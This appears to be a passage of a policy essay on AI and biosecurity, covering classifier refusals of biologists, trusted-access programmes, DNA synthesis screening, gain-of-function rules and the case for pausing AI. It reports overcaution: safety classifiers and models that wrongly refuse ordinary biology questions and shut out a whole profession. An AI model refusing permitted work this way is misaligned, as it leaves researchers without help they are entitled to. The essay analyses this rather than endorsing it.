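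Because dangerous requests are rare, blocking them mostly affects innocent users. Suppose, with invented figures, that biologists send a million requests and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous requests and nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Even if engineers halve the rate of wrongful blocks to 1%, about 99% of the blocked requests will still be harmless.

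Figures on how often AI models refuse biologists' requests are hard to find. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a version of its classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic. But that average includes lawyers and programmers, who rarely ask about viruses. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

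When a model refuses a scientist's question, the scientist can often reword it or use a weaker model, losing an hour or so. People who study pathogens to defend against them lose more, because their legitimate questions look most like dangerous ones. The loss is also greater when a company shuts out a whole profession, as Anthropic did when its Fable models refused professional biology questions. However, Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* told applicants that projects likely to trigger the company's biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions.

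### Who gets trusted access?

Trusted access gives vetted users AI capabilities that are restricted for everyone else. OpenAI offers it at two levels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations can apply to use the company's main models for biology or its specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, which became available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026.

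OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* gives the terms for the main models. An applicant must prove its identity and describe research that fits its institution's mission. On the form, it also confirms that it has a way to report misconduct, reviews who has access, and has put a named person in charge of watching for misuse by insiders. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

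Anthropic opened a verification programme for life-science institutions in September 2026, after working with the US government on access to its Mythos models. Anthropic keeps 30 days of records, which it can use to investigate if something goes wrong.

The attention to insiders is sensible. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would have passed almost any check of his employer and profession. Vetting institutions is therefore a good way to keep out strangers, but it needs to be combined with monitoring.

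These requirements suit universities and drug companies, which already have security staff. A start-up with three employees will find them harder to meet, and a scientist with no institution may not qualify at all. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund, which leaves users with little protection. A public body could instead verify scientists once, on behalf of every developer, and hear appeals. Laboratories would not have to repeat the paperwork, but the system would be slower to set up, and one mistaken approval would give someone access to every developer's models.

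For now, companies set the details of trusted access themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its code of practice includes biological weapons among those risks. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Neither law specifies which biologists a company must serve.

### Checking orders for DNA

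A model can supply instructions, but making a pathogen also requires physical material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies, and some own benchtop machines that make it. Screening means comparing the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is.

In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the order (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Large suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the following years, but nobody could require the others to do so.

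On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out what those suppliers must do. They must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

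Biosecurity researchers quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, generally welcome the policy but see gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that it leaves out the shortest sequences and everyone without federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, must write the standards and test the software but may not get enough money to do so.

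The exemption for privately funded research matters most for company science. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Large suppliers may screen orders for this research anyway, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

| | What applies in December 2026 | What is proposed |
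|---|---|---|
| United States | Government policy that binds recipients of federal life-science funding | Laws covering suppliers regardless of who funds the customer |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance for all suppliers and users | Ministers are considering a legal requirement |
| European Union | No EU-wide screening requirement | A law covering all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |

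AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a US Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every supplier with American customers. The bill and its House counterpart will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early on.

Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify the customer for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers might make screening compulsory by amending existing law. The European Commission's law, proposed in December 2025, would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted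 in 2027.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed a letter in favour of it in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). It is easy for AI companies to support because another industry would pay most of the cost. They would also benefit, since good screening makes it safer to sell help with biology and could eventually let them loosen their classifiers. The DNA makers have a different reason, which is that those that already screen have to compete with suppliers that save money by not screening.

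The cost of screening looks modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how likely a rare disaster is and how much screening would reduce that risk. The costs are more certain, and small suppliers can use free software, such as the tool described in *Closing the implementation gap*. However, Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost of regulation more easily, so badly designed rules could entrench them.

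A broad American law would also reach well beyond the United States. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

Screening software will need updating as AI design tools improve, because a fixed list of dangerous sequences will become less useful. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past some screening software. The team worked with suppliers to improve the software before publishing, but it still missed a few of them.

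### Risky experiments and company laboratories

The United States also tightened its rules on experiments in 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Before any federal agency can fund a project that might fall into this category, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

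Several infectious-disease and biosafety experts told Infection Control Today (2026) that the ban could leave the country less ready for outbreaks, because some carefully controlled experiments show how a pathogen might change. Their worry is reasonable given how broad the definition is. The ban's effect will depend largely on how the review body treats borderline projects. Federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

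This policy does not prohibit AI companies from doing purely computational work, even designing new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but monitoring does not commit anyone to act.

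Universities that receive federal life-science funding must report their risky research every year, even when someone else pays for it. Laboratories that get no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. A company that funds an experiment at a university may therefore face more scrutiny than one that does the same experiment in its own lab.

Company laboratories do face some regulation, though. Any American laboratory, public or private, must register with the government before it handles certain listed pathogens and toxins, and its staff must pass security checks. Britain and the EU go further, with laws on genetically modified microbes that apply whoever pays for the work and require official consent before a laboratory starts the riskier kinds. There is no sign that Anthropic plans such research. But a company that builds a laboratory for general biology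 can change its projects quickly, so it makes sense to settle the rules before it does.

The simplest reform would be to give private laboratories in the United States the same duties as publicly funded ones. The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous privately funded research, and has asked officials to explore the options. The cost to a large AI company would be trivial. American universities already have biosafety committees with outside members, and many drug companies have set them up voluntarily. The expense would be harder for a small biotechnology company to bear, so it would be fairer to base the duties on how risky the experiments are than to impose them on every laboratory.

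### Do future cures justify faster AI development?

All these safeguards slow somebody down, and some people think slowing AI is deadly. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He reasons that if AI is going to cure diseases, people will die of them during any delay.

To put numbers on the argument, suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, about as many as cancer now causes, and that delaying AI postpones this benefit by the same length of time. Suppose also that advanced AI has some chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and that the delay gives developers time to reduce that chance. The delay saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance by more than the amount in the last column.

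| Delay to cures | Deaths that earlier cures would have prevented | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | About 70,000 | About 1 in 120,000 |
| Six weeks | About 1.2 million | About 1 in 7,000 |
| One year | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| Ten years | 100 million | 1 in 80 |

Andreessen is right that even a short delay could lead to a great many deaths, but a small reduction in a very large risk would prevent more. His argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against a six-week one. It is stronger still for people who expect AI to prevent nearly all deaths, including from old age. To justify a delay, they would need a risk reduction six times as large, or about 1 in 13 for a ten-year delay, because about 60 million people die each year.

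The table leaves out future generations, whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing, and disasters that kill only some people. Including either would favour caution. But it is also based on the assumption that a delay makes AI safer. Opponents of a pause can reply that the risk may go up if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Whether a delay would reduce the risk is the most important question, and counting cancer deaths does not help to answer it.

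Another weak point is the assumption that a delay in AI delays cures by the same amount. Much of a drug's development takes place in trials, and a company with a backlog of untested molecules can keep testing them while it waits for a better model. As of April 2026, no drug that AI had fully discovered or designed had passed phase 3 trials, according to Axios. Getting a new model a few weeks later would probably make little difference to patients in the near future. Such a delay could matter more over decades if AI gradually takes over the steps that are slow today.

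People who want cures sooner can also speed up the other steps. The first Covid-19 vaccines won authorisation 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. That was partly because governments paid companies to overlap their trials and build factories before the results were in. AI had little to do with it. (It also helped that scientists had spent years on the underlying technology, and that so many people were catching the disease.)

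### How much time does a pause buy?

In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what people intend). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

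Starting the training run six weeks late causes an estimated overall delay of only three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime and its researchers can bring better methods to the run. Other companies also keep training their own models. The three-day estimate comes from a forecasting model rather than a measurement, but it would have to be ten times too low for the overall delay to reach a month.

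If useful capabilities also slip by only a few days, the delay does far less harm than critics of pauses fear, but it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare. Its value depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Fixing a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model could easily justify the delay, but if Anthropic finds nothing to fix, the delay would be a small waste.

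A longer or more general pause would allow more time, but it would need rival companies, and probably rival governments, to take part. It would also delay cures further.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. This may matter more to working scientists, because a biologist gains nothing from a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, however quickly the company trains it. Trusted access could help by letting vetted laboratories use a model before it is safe to offer to everyone.

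### Could specialised systems do the job?

AlphaFold has helped biologists enormously, though it can't write a computer program or hold a conversation. This suggests a compromise in which companies keep building specialised scientific systems but stop making general ones more powerful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued for something close to this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants people to build AI tools that stay under human control, and to hold off on general systems that could replace or overpower humans.

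Building specialised AI instead of general AI is plausible in drug design. Isomorphic Labs has raised billions of dollars for a specialised system, so investors do not insist on a general one. A program that predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein also has no obvious way to escape human control.

General AI models are already producing discoveries, including many of the mathematical results of 2026. In biology, Claude designed proteins by choosing among specialised AI programs, running them and judging their output. Anthropic used one general model with all six of its drug-development partners, on tasks ranging from designing antibodies to checking manufacturing documents. A specialised system for each of those tasks would need its own data and engineers.

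Specialised systems could therefore deliver a good part of the benefit for patients, at least for now. They would deliver much less in mathematics and in fields without a public archive like the one AlphaFold learned from. The compromise gives up more of the potential benefit each year that general models improve.

Limiting AI to specialised systems would also do little about biological weapons. A specialised model of proteins or viruses may help someone make such a weapon more than a chatbot would, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. The limit mainly addresses the danger of losing control of a very capable general system, so a government worried about terrorism would still need DNA screening, controls on data and rules for laboratories.

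### Building the protection first

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that protect people, especially from other technologies, and slowing down dangerous ones where possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in 2002. In biology, protective technologies include vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly, monitoring of sewage for new pathogens, and better air filters. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI can help with such protection deserves at least as much attention as how it threatens biosecurity.

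The approach is attractive partly because it does not depend on anyone agreeing to a pause. It also protects against natural outbreaks, so the money is not wasted if no terrorist ever uses AI. Gronvall makes a similar case for spending more on vaccines and hospitals, and regards DNA screening as only one measure among many. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has one chapter on prevention and four on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and making society more resilient.

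Companies usually have little reason to develop a vaccine against a disease that does not exist yet, because they cannot sell many doses. Governments have begun to fill the gap. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British programme to use AI against biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. OpenAI gives selected developers and governments free use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as early-warning systems and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. This is all voluntary, and OpenAI could end its part at any time.

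Google DeepMind has developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which offers a different kind of protection. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that marks the protein without impairing its function. A DNA supplier could use the mark to recognise designs from a responsible developer's system and approve them faster. But someone with bad intentions would use a system that adds no mark, so suppliers would still have to examine unmarked orders carefully.

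It is also hard to keep protective and dangerous research apart. A model that predicts which mutations will let a virus escape a vaccine can help a manufacturer update the vaccine in advance, but it could also help someone choose mutations that make the virus evade the vaccine. The approach works best for technologies with almost no harmful use, such as air filters and sewage monitoring. Unfortunately, these depend more on pipes, pumps and building work than on AI, so a faster model will not bring them much sooner.

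### Who decides what scientists can study?

Companies gain power over research by owning the best models and most of the chips, and safety rules do not address this. The most direct remedy is for governments to give scientists their own computing power.

The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024. It gives academics computing time, data and models, many of them from companies. An official task force had proposed a full version at $2.6 billion over six years, and bipartisan bills would make the programme permanent. Universities support the programme, as do many technology companies, some of which would sell it chips and cloud services. Britain has already spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips.

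None of this would let a university compete with a frontier AI developer. A budget of $2.6 billion would last about seven weeks at the rate Anthropic spent on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. But Isambard-AI has more than twice as many chips as Meta used for its atlas of 600 million protein structures, so public computers can support specialised scientific models. They can also run open-weight models for scientists who want to repeat an analysis years later. Scientists have more independence when the government owns the machines than when it relies on companies to donate time on theirs.

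Conditions on government partnerships would cost taxpayers much less. In 2022 the White House gave federal agencies until the end of 2025 to make papers from the research they fund free to read as soon as they are published. Libraries and patient groups had campaigned for this, while many publishers objected. The government could extend the principle to AI companies that work with public laboratories. For example, it could require them to keep a record of everything their models tried. The main drawback is that a company may offer less if the terms are strict, though the Department of Energy is in a strong position to bargain.

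Competition law already applies to AI companies, but it was not written with research agendas in mind. An American company usually has to notify the government and wait 30 days before completing a purchase worth more than about $134 million. Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, for more than $400 million, was above that threshold. Officials can try to block a deal that would harm competition, but they cannot order the buyer to keep studying a particular disease.

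There is good evidence that some acquisitions end useful research. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that 5% to 7% of acquisitions in the drug industry were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down a project that threatened its own product. An AI developer with no drugs on sale has no such motive. It is more likely to do harm by buying a tool that many laboratories rely on and making it work badly with rival models. Regulators who review these deals should therefore look at who else uses the tool, even when the company that makes it is small. Start-up investors tend to oppose tougher reviews because they often get their money back by selling to a large company.

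Governments can also force a dominant company to share what it has discovered, as the 1956 antitrust settlement did with AT&T's patents. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut them out. The remedy was slow, however, coming seven years after the government filed its case.
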